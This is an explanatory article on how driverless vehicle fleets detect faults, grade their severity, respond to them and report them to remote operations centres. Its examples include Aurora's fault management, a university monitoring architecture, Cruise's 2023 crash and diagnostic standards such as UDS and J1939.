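# Remote Fault Reporting as Oversight of Driverless Vehicle Fleets

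## Driverless fleets and the work a driver used to do

A driverless fleet is a group of cars or trucks that carry passengers or goods on public roads without a human driver, while a company oversees them remotely. Besides steering, a driver notices a soft tyre or a warning lamp, decides whether the trip can continue, and deals with what follows if it can't. Without a driver, equipment on the vehicle has to detect such defects and report them to the company. Remote fault reporting covers the whole chain, from the equipment that detects a defect to the people who repair it.

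If the roof lidar on an empty robotaxi, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, loses range over several days, there is no passenger to notice, and people on the pavement see an ordinary car. A software check on board therefore has to detect the problem first, by finding that the lidar's readings are too weak or disagree with those of the cameras. How early it does so depends on how much loss the check tolerates. The vehicle then sends the operator a fault report, a message that something in the vehicle is wrong or degraded. Staff may read it within seconds, or when they next bring up that vehicle on a screen. Motional's *Controlling the Fleet* (2024) describes a Las Vegas command centre where the robotaxi developer's specialists could see tyre pressure and sensor condition for every active car, and could call a car with a bad sensor back to the garage. A technician there would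 be the first person to look at the lidar itself. If the loss stays too small to trigger the check, nobody learns of it until an inspection, or until the car reacts late to something on the road.

### Level 4 and the driving task

Most of the vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), in which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. The international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is technically equivalent. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, still cited the 2021 edition in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in March 2026.

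The levels divide up the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task also includes planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users, but not choosing a destination or departure time. Drafters of the United Nations rules on automated driving use almost the same wording, "real-time operational and tactical functions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A UN forum adopted those rules, the first global ones of their kind, in June 2026, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). SAE International's list of driving subtasks does not include calming a passenger or setting out a warning triangle.

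At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 software helps with steering, speed or both, and the person must supervise it. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system still needs somebody ready to take over, whereas a Level 4 system must handle the situation itself if something breaks or if the vehicle is about to leave the conditions the system was designed for. These conditions, called the operational design domain, may include a set of streets, a range of weather or certain hours of the day. A Level 5 system has no limits on where or when it can drive.

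A driverless vehicle usually deals with a fault by stopping. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip, and the minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets it there. Depending on the failure and the road, the vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot.

Two of SAE International's examples show the difference between Levels 3 and 4. When a tyre bursts on a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat feels the car handle badly, takes over, switches on the hazard lamps and steers to the shoulder. That person has to react to such an obvious failure whether or not the ADS raises an alert. When a sticking brake caliper pulls a Level 4 car to the left, the ADS has to recognise the deviation, correct it and continue in a reduced mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition.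 Passengers may well feel the pull, but they have no role in operating the vehicle.

### Faults, failures and unclear situations

A fault is an abnormal condition in a component or in software that can make the vehicle fail to do what it should. A failure is the loss of the function. For example, a lidar that has lost some of its range has a fault, and if this stops the ADS from detecting objects reliably, a failure has occurred. SAE International has no separate entry for "fault", but it defines a narrower idea, a system failure that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis.

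Many defects never reach that point. In one example from SAE International, the glass drops out of a door mirror on a motorway. The automated driving system drives as well as before, and SAE does not expect the person in the seat to notice. In another, a computing module fails on a Level 4 vehicle, and a redundant module takes over long enough to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The operator would want to know about both, though with very different urgency.

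A vehicle with no fault can also stop because its software cannot work out what to do, for example when it meets roadworks that are missing from its map or an object in the lane that it cannot identify. It then sends a person a request for advice, called a help request. Answering one requires somebody who can make sense of a street through the vehicle's cameras, whereas a fault report requires somebody who knows the machine and can judge whether it is fit to continue.

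Help requests and fault reports can overlap. A dirty camera may first show up as an object that the software cannot classify, so the vehicle asks for advice about the object when the problem is the lens. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, puts both kinds of trigger into a single "fault and support detection" step. It also notes that little has been published about these centres. What operators do publish concerns help requests far more than fault data, and findings about one may not hold for the other, since a company that answers questions about roadworks quickly may still be slow to act on a weak brake.

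### Monitoring, assisting and driving from a distance

Remote monitoring means watching the state of vehicles from a distance without giving them instructions, as when Motional's specialist reads tyre pressures off a dashboard. Rudin and colleagues observe that information flows mostly from the vehicles to the staff. This information includes fault reports and telemetry, the measurements a vehicle sends while in service. A vehicle may also send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals. A missing heartbeat means that the sender or the link has failed.

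Remote assistance means giving a vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps doing the driving. In SAE International's example, a Level 4 vehicle stops because something in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. At Motional, staff can draw a path for a stuck vehicle to follow.

In remote driving, a distant person directly controls the vehicle's motion. In SAE International's example, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus has a system failure and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard over a wireless link.

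These definitions agree on the easy cases but are less settled on an order to stop. Under SAE International's definition, remote assistance begins when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. Rudin and colleagues also count requests that staff initiate, such as telling a vehicle to go to a minimal risk condition. This addition matters for faults because a vehicle that has not detected its own defect will not send a request for assistance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, extends remote assistance to advice for passengers and other road users. However, its definition of remote driving includes "safety-critical intervention" from beyond line of sight, so a remote order to stop might count as assistance under one set of definitions and driving under another.

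The wording reflects a dispute about responsibility. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives its main benefit as efficiency, because the fleet operator avoids the cost and delay of sending someone to free a stuck vehicle. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the test should be whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone, not whether that person has a steering wheel. He cites a Waymo robotaxi that went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. That case did not involve a defective vehicle, but his objection also applies to a staff member who clears a car with a doubtful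 sensor to finish its trip.

### What a person on board takes care of

A trained person in the vehicle, whether an ordinary driver or the safety driver of a test car, has oversight duties that go well beyond the driving task:

- Noticing defects. People feel a vibration through the seat, smell hot brakes and hear a loose panel, usually without looking for any of them. SAE International calls this receptivity and separates it from monitoring: somebody can become aware of a fire alarm without having watched the alarm. A careful driver also walks round the vehicle before setting off.
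- Judging severity. A warning lamp may justify stopping at once, driving gently to the next exit or booking a service for next week. The driver weighs the symptom against the load, the weather and the road ahead.
- Taking control. The driver can override a driver-assistance feature that misbehaves, and can steer a damaged vehicle to a better place to stop. Rudin and colleagues draw the contrast with aviation, where air traffic controllers deal with a pilot who sits in the cockpit and can fly the aircraft by hand.
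- Helping passengers. Somebody may feel ill, refuse to wear a seat belt or want to get out in a bad spot, and after a breakdown people want to know what happens next.
- Securing the scene. This starts with hazard lamps and, for a truck, warning triangles on the road behind. It also includes moving people out of danger, calling the emergency services and telling them what they need to know when they arrive.
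- Answering for the vehicle. The police know whom to speak to, and so does the other driver after a collision. The person at the wheel can also lose a licence, or face a court.

Driverless operation divides these duties among several parties. The ADS monitors the vehicle's performance and brings it to a stop. SAE International groups much of the rest under fleet operations: checking that vehicles are ready for service, managing emergencies and breakdowns, repairing the vehicles and acting as the responsible agent towards police and emergency responders. Some of this work can be done from hundreds of kilometres away, but recovery and repair must be done on site, so Rudin and colleagues treat local teams as a necessary complement to a remote centre. The law on who is responsible for the vehicle differs from place to place.

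### From one desk per car to round-the-clock centres

An operations centre is the staff, tools and premises a company uses to monitor and support its fleet. According to Rudin and colleagues, these centres began with one remote operator for one vehicle. Fleet Management Weekly's *Remote Control Roadside Assistance* describes an early example, in which a technician for the company Phantom Auto sat at a console with several screens, a steering wheel and pedals, and drove a stuck car out of trouble over a cellular connection. Motional decided against remote driving because, in its view, it would need a connection with no delay and constant high quality, and neither was available.

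SAE International added remote assistance and remote driving to its definitions slightly before the business developed. The interviewer in its *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) thought both were still a little way off. By 2025, Rudin and colleagues were describing organisations that run day and night and handle passenger support, incident response, security and route planning as well as assistance to vehicles. Their account draws on data from two centres and the experience of experts who had worked at others, so it may not fit every company.

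Most of these centres grew piecemeal, fitting new roles into their original premises. Companies often built their assistance tools to prove that the basic function worked and thought about measurement later, and many centres now struggle to access their own operational data. This is a problem for fault reporting, since a warning is of little use if staff cannot retrieve or interpret it. Some operators hire contractors for much of the front-line work. Some run a few central sites and others run one beside each deployment, and nobody has yet established which arrangement works better. It is also unclear how far a centre is a safety function. Companies intend it to keep trips on schedule, but Rudin and colleagues warn that early versions may affect safety-critical aspects of vehicle performance, and they want such functions tested accordingly.

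The fleets these centres serve have grown quickly. Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*, a Greek report that draws on the International Energy Agency, puts the world total at about 8,000 robotaxis, mostly in the United States and China. That count excludes driverless trucks.

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, is the largest operator in the United States. It had roughly 2,500 vehicles in November 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous ride-hailing grows in key US markets* (2025). By autumn 2026 it had about 4,000 in 15 American cities and was selling half a million rides a week, as Lautier reports in *Robotaxis*; Dnews gives 14 cities. Vehicles in a fleet that size share software, components and mobile networks, so one event can disable or degrade many of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

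Zoox, which builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, is much smaller. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* found that Zoox was offering free rides in San Francisco, but visitors not on its invitation list could travel only from a single storefront to about a dozen destinations. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had passed 20 million rides in total by February 2026 and runs without drivers in cities including Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan. Europe is at an earlier stage. Pony.ai and its partner Verne have begun driverless trials with passengers in Zagreb, and WeRide plans a commercial service in Zurich with Uber, subject to approval.

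Tesla is harder to classify. All its robotaxis in California still had safety drivers at the wheel when Understanding Robots tried them in autumn 2026, so a person still handles the on-board duties there. Its driverless fleet is growing in Texas. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) counted 1,302 Tesla vehicles in the state's register on 11 November, up from 739 a month earlier, compared with 1,297 for Waymo. The register lists the vehicles each company is allowed to run without a driver, but not how many are in service on a given day or whether a safety monitor is riding in them.

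## How a vehicle detects a fault and responds on its own

The equipment that detects a fault on a driverless vehicle also has to assess how serious the fault is and respond to it. In the most urgent cases, it has to finish responding before anyone in the operations centre knows about the problem. Many of the methods come from ordinary cars, which have tested their own brakes and airbags for decades. An ordinary car lights a lamp on the dashboard and the driver decides what to do, so a driverless vehicle needs a rule to replace the driver's decision.

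### From start-up tests to run-time monitors

Detection begins before the vehicle moves. As the computers start, they check their memory, confirm that their software is the approved version and send test signals to the sensors, brakes and steering. Some tests, such as switching off the main brake circuit to check that the backup works, are safe only at this stage. If a test fails, the vehicle should stay in the depot. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), from an American developer of driverless trucks, describes fault software that can prevent the automated driving system from engaging.

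A start-up test covers only one moment, so other checks run throughout the trip. The simplest is a range check, which tests whether a reading is physically possible. A tyre-pressure sensor that reports a pressure below zero has almost certainly failed. A plausibility check compares readings with each other or with earlier ones. If three wheels are turning at 30 km/h and the fourth appears stationary, its speed sensor may have failed, the wheel may have locked, or something may be holding it. The check detects only that the readings disagree, so engineers have to decide in advance which explanation the software should assume.

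Vehicles also carry several sensors that measure the same thing. With two of them, a disagreement reveals a fault but not which sensor has it. With three, the software can reject the reading that differs from the other two, as long as those two don't share a defect. Cameras and lidars are harder to compare because they measure different properties of a scene, and heavy rain can degrade both at once. Aurora's software therefore also assesses the range and quality of the signal from its sensors. If a lens is dirty, nozzles clean it with air and washer fluid, and if that doesn't help enough, the truck pulls over. A sensor that drifts slowly can pass all these checks for a long time.

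A frozen computer cannot report its own failure, so engineers add a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that counts down to zero unless the running software keeps resetting it. If the resets stop, the circuit restarts the computer or passes control to a backup. A simple watchdog cannot detect wrong results, because a program can keep resetting the timer while it miscalculates the distance to the car ahead.

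Some checks are built into the computer chips. *Fault Management Unit (FMU)*, part of chip designer Arm's documentation for one of its platforms, describes a unit that collects error information from the connections between a chip's components and compiles it into a record that software can read. The unit sends one kind of signal for critical errors and another for the rest. It also checks for latent faults, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. For example, a backup circuit may fail unnoticed while the main one still works.

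When a check fails, the control unit usually stores a diagnostic trouble code, a short code for the component and the type of problem. It often also stores the speed, temperature and other values at that moment. In an ordinary car, a mechanic reads the codes through a socket under the dashboard. In a driverless vehicle, the codes can also be used as the content of a fault report. A code identifies the check that failed, but not always the part that caused the failure. For example, a weak battery can produce codes from several healthy control units.

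Maintenance records published by Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company that General Motors then controlled, show this process working as intended. Early on 2 October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco sent a request to recalibrate its right front camera. The company opened a work order at 4:33 a.m. Staff cleaned the sensors, ran calibration tests to confirm that the problem was gone, and closed the order shortly before noon. The same car hit a pedestrian that evening, but investigators found no sign that the camera or any other faulty part contributed to the crash.

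These checks look for equipment that has stopped working properly. Perception software, which identifies objects from sensor data, can also fail when all the equipment works, because it learned from examples and may encounter something unlike any of them. The ISO 26262 standard covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though the system works as designed. Run-time monitors address the second kind of problem by estimating how far the current input is from the software's training data. For instance, an autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images. If it rebuilds an image badly, the scene is probably unfamiliar. An alert from such a monitor may therefore lead to a help request instead of a fault report.

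### Aurora's fault management system

Aurora combines many of these checks in a fault management system for its trucks. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) divides the system's work into detection, diagnosis and response. The components constantly send each other the results of their health checks, and a failed check counts as a fault. The system then estimates how much the fault affects the truck's ability to drive safely. If the truck can't continue as normal, the system selects a response, such as driving more slowly or pulling onto the shoulder. The motion planner, which works out the truck's path, then fits this response to the surrounding traffic.

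Engineers choose the responses to faults beforehand. According to Aurora, the software keeps a checklist of items to monitor and links each possible failure to a particular response. It also considers the state of the whole vehicle. After a tyre blowout, for example, it checks the other systems before deciding whether, when and how to pull over. A truck can pull over safely only if it can still steer and brake, so Aurora duplicates the steering, braking, power, communication and computing systems. Aurora calls the risk of a main system and its backup failing together for the same reason "very small" but gives no number.

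Where possible, the system drives the truck to a preferred stopping place on a frontage road, where other traffic is less likely to hit it and a recovery crew can reach it more easily than on the shoulder of a busy highway. If the fault clears on the way, the truck continues its route. If the fault clears after the truck has stopped, the truck may set off again once a remote assistance specialist approves.

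The truck therefore stops itself, and the remote specialist has a role in restarting it. This is consistent with a 2022 statement by Aurora's co-founder Sterling Anderson, who expected the system to lay the groundwork for operation without people in the truck, escort vehicles or "remote human fallback systems" (James, 2022, *Aurora successfully demonstrates AV fault management system*). A second instalment of Aurora's *Capability spotlight* describes training the system to recover from a fault and return to the road, so that faults disrupt the service no more than necessary.

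Aurora began testing fault responses on public highways in Texas in June 2022, with two vehicle operators in the truck. One operator cut off a sensor's data through the truck's interface. In Aurora's example, the system traced the problem to the front centre lidar and rated its loss as a possible critical risk. It switched on the hazard lights, slowed the truck, searched for a wide enough shoulder and stopped there. An operator then drove back onto the highway.

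The company said its trucks completed dozens of these tests every day, but it gave no success rate or detection times. A data stream that stops is also one of the easier faults to detect. The tests are good evidence that the truck can pull over after losing a lidar, but much weaker evidence that it would notice a lidar that still sends data of poor quality.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

A research group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany is mainly concerned with poor-quality data. Its paper, *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), proposes an architecture for vehicles whose perception software may produce a plausible but wrong picture of the road. The "cage" is a set of monitors on the vehicle, and "connected" refers to the link to a remote control centre.

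The vehicle runs several perception models at once, each using different sensors or methods and producing its own list of nearby objects. A Function Monitor compares the lists only within a Safe Zone, an area around the car that it recalculates from speed, steering angle, braking distance and the car's dimensions. If the type, distance or size of an object differs across the models by more than the limits set in a hazard analysis, the monitor raises a flag, and the vehicle should exclude the model whose output differs from the majority.

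An Anomaly Monitor checks for scenes missing from the models' training data. These may contain an unknown object or a known one behaving oddly, such as a cyclist riding on the back wheel. All the models may be wrong at once in such a scene, so a vote among them would not help. In this design, the car switches to a simpler program that groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. This program is cruder but does not depend on training data. The car can then continue under restrictions or stop. Both monitors also trigger a recording, which engineers can use to retrain the models.

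The group tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the Function Monitor, they stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed the box in the vehicle's path. The camera-based model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar-based model recognised no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. The car had only two models, so a majority vote could not identify a faulty one, and the test did not show the system excluding a faulty model and driving on.

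To test the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The perception model could recognise pedestrians, but not in that position. The monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the model on the recording, it recognised the person as a pedestrian, so the monitor no longer raised a flag. Without a flag, the car made no automatic emergency stop, and the ordinary driving software had to avoid the person. The second run used the kind of scene the model had just been trained on, so it is weak evidence about other anomalies.

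Aslam and colleagues describe this as a first, qualitative evaluation. They tested each monitor separately and have not yet validated the switch to the simpler program. They also do not report a false alarm rate, which matters on public roads because a car that brakes hard whenever two models disagree could cause collisions.

### Grades of severity and their responses

Once the software has detected a fault, it must determine how far the vehicle can still go. Cruise used five grades, which it called degraded states, based on how much driving ability remained rather than which part had failed.

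| Grade | Condition of the vehicle | Response on the road | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless hidden malfunction, full driving ability | Continues until the end of the shift | Service and maintenance |
| DS2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter driving limits if necessary | Returns to the depot for repair, with no new trips |
| DS3 | Malfunction that puts safe driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road, parks and switches on the hazard lights | Field team collects it |
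| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Backup system slows the car gradually and steers it away from places such as junctions | Field team collects it |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane | Field team collects it |

The first two grades allow the vehicle to continue driving, whereas the other three lead to a minimal risk manoeuvre. A more serious fault is likely to leave the car stopped in a worse place, because it needs working sensors, steering and brakes to reach a better one. A car with a DS3 fault can look for a gap at the roadside, while one with a DS5 fault may stop in moving traffic, where another driver could hit it. "Minimal risk" therefore means the lowest risk the vehicle can still achieve, which may be considerable. If many cars stop in their lanes at once, they can also block a street.

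For the last grades, the equipment that stops the car has to work without the main computer. Continental, a German supplier, describes an independent safety control unit with its own automation for carrying out the minimal risk manoeuvre, so the main computer can switch off without leaving the car uncontrolled.

Fixed grades have an advantage over a driver's judgement because engineers can test them in advance and every car in the fleet applies them the same way. However, engineers have to set the thresholds without knowing the circumstances of each fault. Thresholds that are too strict will stop healthy vehicles on busy roads, and thresholds that are too loose will let damaged vehicles keep carrying passengers. Rudin and colleagues include forced minimal risk manoeuvres among ten proposed measures of how well an operations centre performs. A high count could mean either that vehicles are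 breaking down often or that the thresholds are too strict.

### How many faults go undetected

No set of checks finds every fault. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of a component's dangerous failures that its checks detect or control, weighted by how often each type of failure occurs. The failures that get past the checks occur at this rate:

Rate of undetected faults = fault rate × (1 − DC)

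Suppose a fleet has 3,000 vehicles that each run 20 hours a day, for a daily total of 60,000 operating hours. With one relevant fault per 100,000 hours, the fleet has 0.6 faults a day, or 219 a year. Checks with 99% coverage miss 1% of these, or about two a year. At 90% coverage, they would miss about 22. These numbers are invented for illustration, and a real vehicle has many components with different fault rates and coverage.

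Even two missed faults a year matter because they can last much longer than detected faults, which take a vehicle out of service or at least lead to a repair. A missed fault stays until an inspection finds it or something goes wrong. If an inspection finds each one after 30 days on average, the fleet in this example spends about 66 vehicle-days a year driving with undetected faults.

The true coverage may also be lower than 99%, because engineers estimate it by listing the ways a component can fail and working out which of them the checks would detect. A failure they overlook does not count against the figure. The formula works best for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Multiplying an hourly rate by the size of the fleet does not describe software errors well, because one error may affect every vehicle with the same version as soon as the right conditions arise.

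More sensitive checks would find more faults but raise more false alarms. Suppose the checks in the same fleet produced one false alarm per 10,000 hours. The operator would receive six false alarms a day, ten for every real fault. If each led to a stop on the shoulder, vehicles without faults would be put at risk several times a day. Staff might also start to assume that alerts are false. An operator could avoid some of these problems by using milder responses when a finding is uncertain, such as lowering the vehicle's speed limit while a second check runs.

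### How much time there is to respond

Even a detected fault can cause a crash if the vehicle responds too late. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time between the occurrence of a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The vehicle must both detect the fault and respond to it within this interval.

The interval depends on the fault and the situation. A slow puncture may leave many minutes, while a steering motor that suddenly pulls to one side on a motorway may leave a second before the vehicle crosses into the next lane. Software that needs a tenth of a second to detect the steering failure and two tenths to switch to a second motor would finish in time.

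A remote person could not do this. The vehicle would have to send a report, and somebody would have to read it, understand it and send an instruction back. In its crash investigation for Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent cites research in which drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to hazards they expected, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected ones at night. A person in an operations centre would be unlikely to respond faster than those drivers, who were already at the wheel, and may be looking at a different vehicle when the alert arrives. At 75 mph (120 km/h), the highest speed limit on the roads where Aurora planned to operate in 2025, a truck travels between 67 and 100 metres in 2 to 3 seconds. A faster data link would not shorten the person's reaction time, and the link might be down.

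The vehicle itself has to deal with any fault that becomes dangerous within a second or two, and it has to stay under control until it stops. In an ordinary car, a driver-assistance feature can often switch itself off when it fails because the driver takes over, but a driverless vehicle that switches off its steering has nobody to take over. A truck braking gently from 75 mph, losing 2 metres per second of speed every second, takes about 17 seconds and 280 metres to stop. Its backup steering and brakes have to work for all of that time, and for longer if the truck has to reach an exit first. Engineers call such a design fail-operational, meaning that the system keeps working after a failure, at least for long enough to stop safely.

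Remote staff can help once the vehicle has stopped, or when a fault develops slowly enough to leave a choice of response. The vehicle's diagnosis determines which of these situations they believe they are in.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A diagnosis can be wrong even when every component works. Cruise commissioned two investigations of its most serious crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into how the company dealt with regulators and one by Exponent into the technical cause. Exponent relied heavily on data and documents from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

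At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against a red signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the approaching driverless Cruise car. She landed about 0.8 seconds before the car reached her. It started braking in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably would not have avoided it either.

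The software then had to classify the collision. It detected the contact correctly, but used the object's last tracked position to locate it on the car's body. Just before the impact, the lidars picked up little more than the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software recorded a collision with the side of the car instead of the front. It had also failed to keep identifying her as a pedestrian, but according to Exponent this did not affect the response, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a person. The wrong location was enough to lower the severity grade. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

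The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the location as suitable. The car dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

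The car stopped because of a second mistaken diagnosis. Its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and after 5.8 seconds the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, but Exponent found no hardware failure that could have contributed to the crash. The readings differed because the woman's body was interfering with the wheel. Without this false fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

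Exponent's comparison with a human driver is less favourable to the car for this part of the crash than for the first impact. Exponent found that an attentive driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was. The driver would not have needed to know which side of the car was involved.

Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona had almost no chance to intervene. The car moved off less than two seconds after the impact, and the chief operating officer wrote in an internal message, transcribed by Luu, that it had moved before the remote connection began. According to Luu's timeline, the centre received a three-second, low-resolution clip with sound at 9:29 p.m. It covered the time immediately after the impact and ended nearly six seconds before the car came to rest. At 9:32 p.m. the car sent a better, 14-second clip, which included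 the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her into the car's path, but not the dragging.

It is less certain what individual staff noticed. About a week later, a Cruise employee interviewed the remote assistance team and wrote down that one operator had seen the pedestrian and heard bumps, and that another had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator. It found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night, apart from the photographs and videos a contractor took at the scene.

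The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. An engineer had worked out what happened from technical data at the remote assistance centre, which included the car's direction and path. The full 45-second video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but staff were not notified of it until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

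The car had diagnosed a side collision followed by a wheel problem, when a person was actually trapped underneath. This error led directly to the pull-over, and it may also have influenced how staff understood the event. Notes from a meeting the morning after the crash include a proposed explanation for NHTSA that remote assistance had characterised the event as a "minor collision", for which the designed response was to pull over. Cruise's incident team had also first graded the event as a minor collision, as Luu notes, and raised it to the highest grade almost two hours later. It is unclear whether staff based their view on the car's classification or on the short clips. Either way, staff cannot independently check a fault report that only repeats the vehicle's own conclusion, so they also need the sensor data behind it.

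Other Cruise cars could have made the same mistake. On 3 October, engineers asked whether the company should ground the fleet until they had improved the detection of pedestrians underneath a car or outside the area very close to it. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it because they judged that the fleet's overall safety record did not justify a shutdown. Five weeks later, Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless vehicles. According to the recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was, including after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise stated that with the new software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The drawback of staying put after more types of collision is that the car remains in traffic, which pulling over was meant to avoid.

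## How fault reports travel to the operator

Staff in the operations centre can act on a fault only after a report of it arrives, and at first they know only what the report contains. How useful they can be therefore depends partly on the route the report takes and how much data the vehicle sends with it. On the night of the Cruise crash, staff began with a three-second clip, and the rest of the car's data took about nine hours to upload.

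### From the lidar to the screen

When a check finds that a robotaxi's roof lidar has lost too much range, the trouble code first travels over the vehicle's internal network to the software that grades faults. Control units for brakes, doors and similar equipment often communicate over a CAN bus, a pair of wires that many units share. A classic CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data. Cameras, lidars and the main computers need faster connections, such as Ethernet.

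The internal network can fail as well. Motional builds its robotaxis on a Hyundai car that monitors its connection to the ADS. If the car loses communication with the control unit between them, it reports the loss to the ADS, which carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026).

A report that leaves the vehicle passes through a gateway, a computer that connects the internal networks to the outside world and blocks unauthorized traffic between them. The gateway sends messages to a cellular modem, urgent ones first. The modem transmits to a nearby mast, and the mobile carrier forwards the data over its own network and the internet to the operator's servers. Software there checks who sent the message, decodes it and adds it to the vehicle's record. Depending on the operator's rules, the report may then appear as an alarm on a specialist's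 screen, as a job in the garage's queue or only as a line in a database.

Motional's fleet staff use a display called Command Center, which shows fault notifications, health indicators, battery level and ride status for every vehicle. It also tracks anomalies that may precede a fault. According to Motional's #DriverlessEd series, staff use the same connection before each trip to confirm that the car is online, that its antennas are sending and receiving, and that its sensors show no errors. This check can find a broken antenna before the car leaves the garage.

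### What a fault report contains

Each operator chooses its own format. A report about the weak lidar might contain the following, with invented values:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Car 2041, software version 8.3 | Identifies the car and others with the same software |
| Time | 14:05:12, when the check failed | Puts events in order even if the report arrives late |
| Position | Coordinates, direction of travel, lane | Shows whether the car is near a safe place to stop |
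| Fault code | Roof lidar, range below limit | Identifies the check that failed |
| Severity | Finish the trip, then return to the depot | Sets the priority for staff |
| Current manoeuvre | Driving at 40 km/h under a reduced speed limit | Shows what the car is already doing about the fault |
| Sensor snapshot | A few seconds of lidar data and one camera image | Lets staff check the diagnosis |

The time field is reliable only if the vehicle's onboard clocks agree. If the lidar's clock runs two seconds behind the main computer's, a power failure that shut down the lidar may appear to have happened after the lidar stopped, and a technician may replace the wrong part.

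The sensor snapshot is the largest part of the report. The other fields fit into about a kilobyte, while a single camera image may take up 200 kilobytes.

### UDS, SOVD and J1939

Unified Diagnostic Services (UDS), published as ISO 14229, is a set of standard requests that a diagnostic tool can send to a vehicle's control units. Control units come from many suppliers, and the standard saves the operator from writing separate software for each one. The requests can read stored trouble codes, read a current value such as a temperature, clear the codes, run a test or load new software. Each code comes with a status byte whose bits show whether the test is failing now, whether it has failed since the codes were last cleared and whether the unit has confirmed the fault. A technician can use these bits to tell a lidar that is failing now from one that failed briefly last week.

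UDS mostly works by request and response, which suits a cable connection in a workshop better than a mobile connection with delays and gaps. Letting a remote computer send the requests that change a control unit's software would also be risky. An operator can avoid both problems by running the diagnostic tool on the vehicle, where it queries the control units over the internal network and passes only the results to the gateway.

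UDS answers are strings of bytes, and software needs a description file from the manufacturer to interpret them. Service-Oriented Vehicle Diagnostics (SOVD), a newer standard from the automotive standards body ASAM, uses ordinary web technology instead. A program requests the faults of a named component at a web-style address and receives structured text with names and values. SOVD also covers logs and programs on the large computers that run automated driving, where UDS offers little. An adapter can translate SOVD requests into UDS for older control units, so a vehicle can use both.

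Heavy trucks commonly use the SAE J1939 standard, under which a control unit with an active fault broadcasts its trouble codes once a second without waiting for a request. The codes identify the affected component or measurement and how it failed. The on-board software has to condense these broadcasts, or a single fault would produce 3,600 reports an hour. It can send one report when the fault appears and another when it clears.

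These standards make the codes readable, but each company still has to write its own rules for grading them, including rules on whether a weak lidar should end a trip.

### Telemetry, event reports and depot uploads

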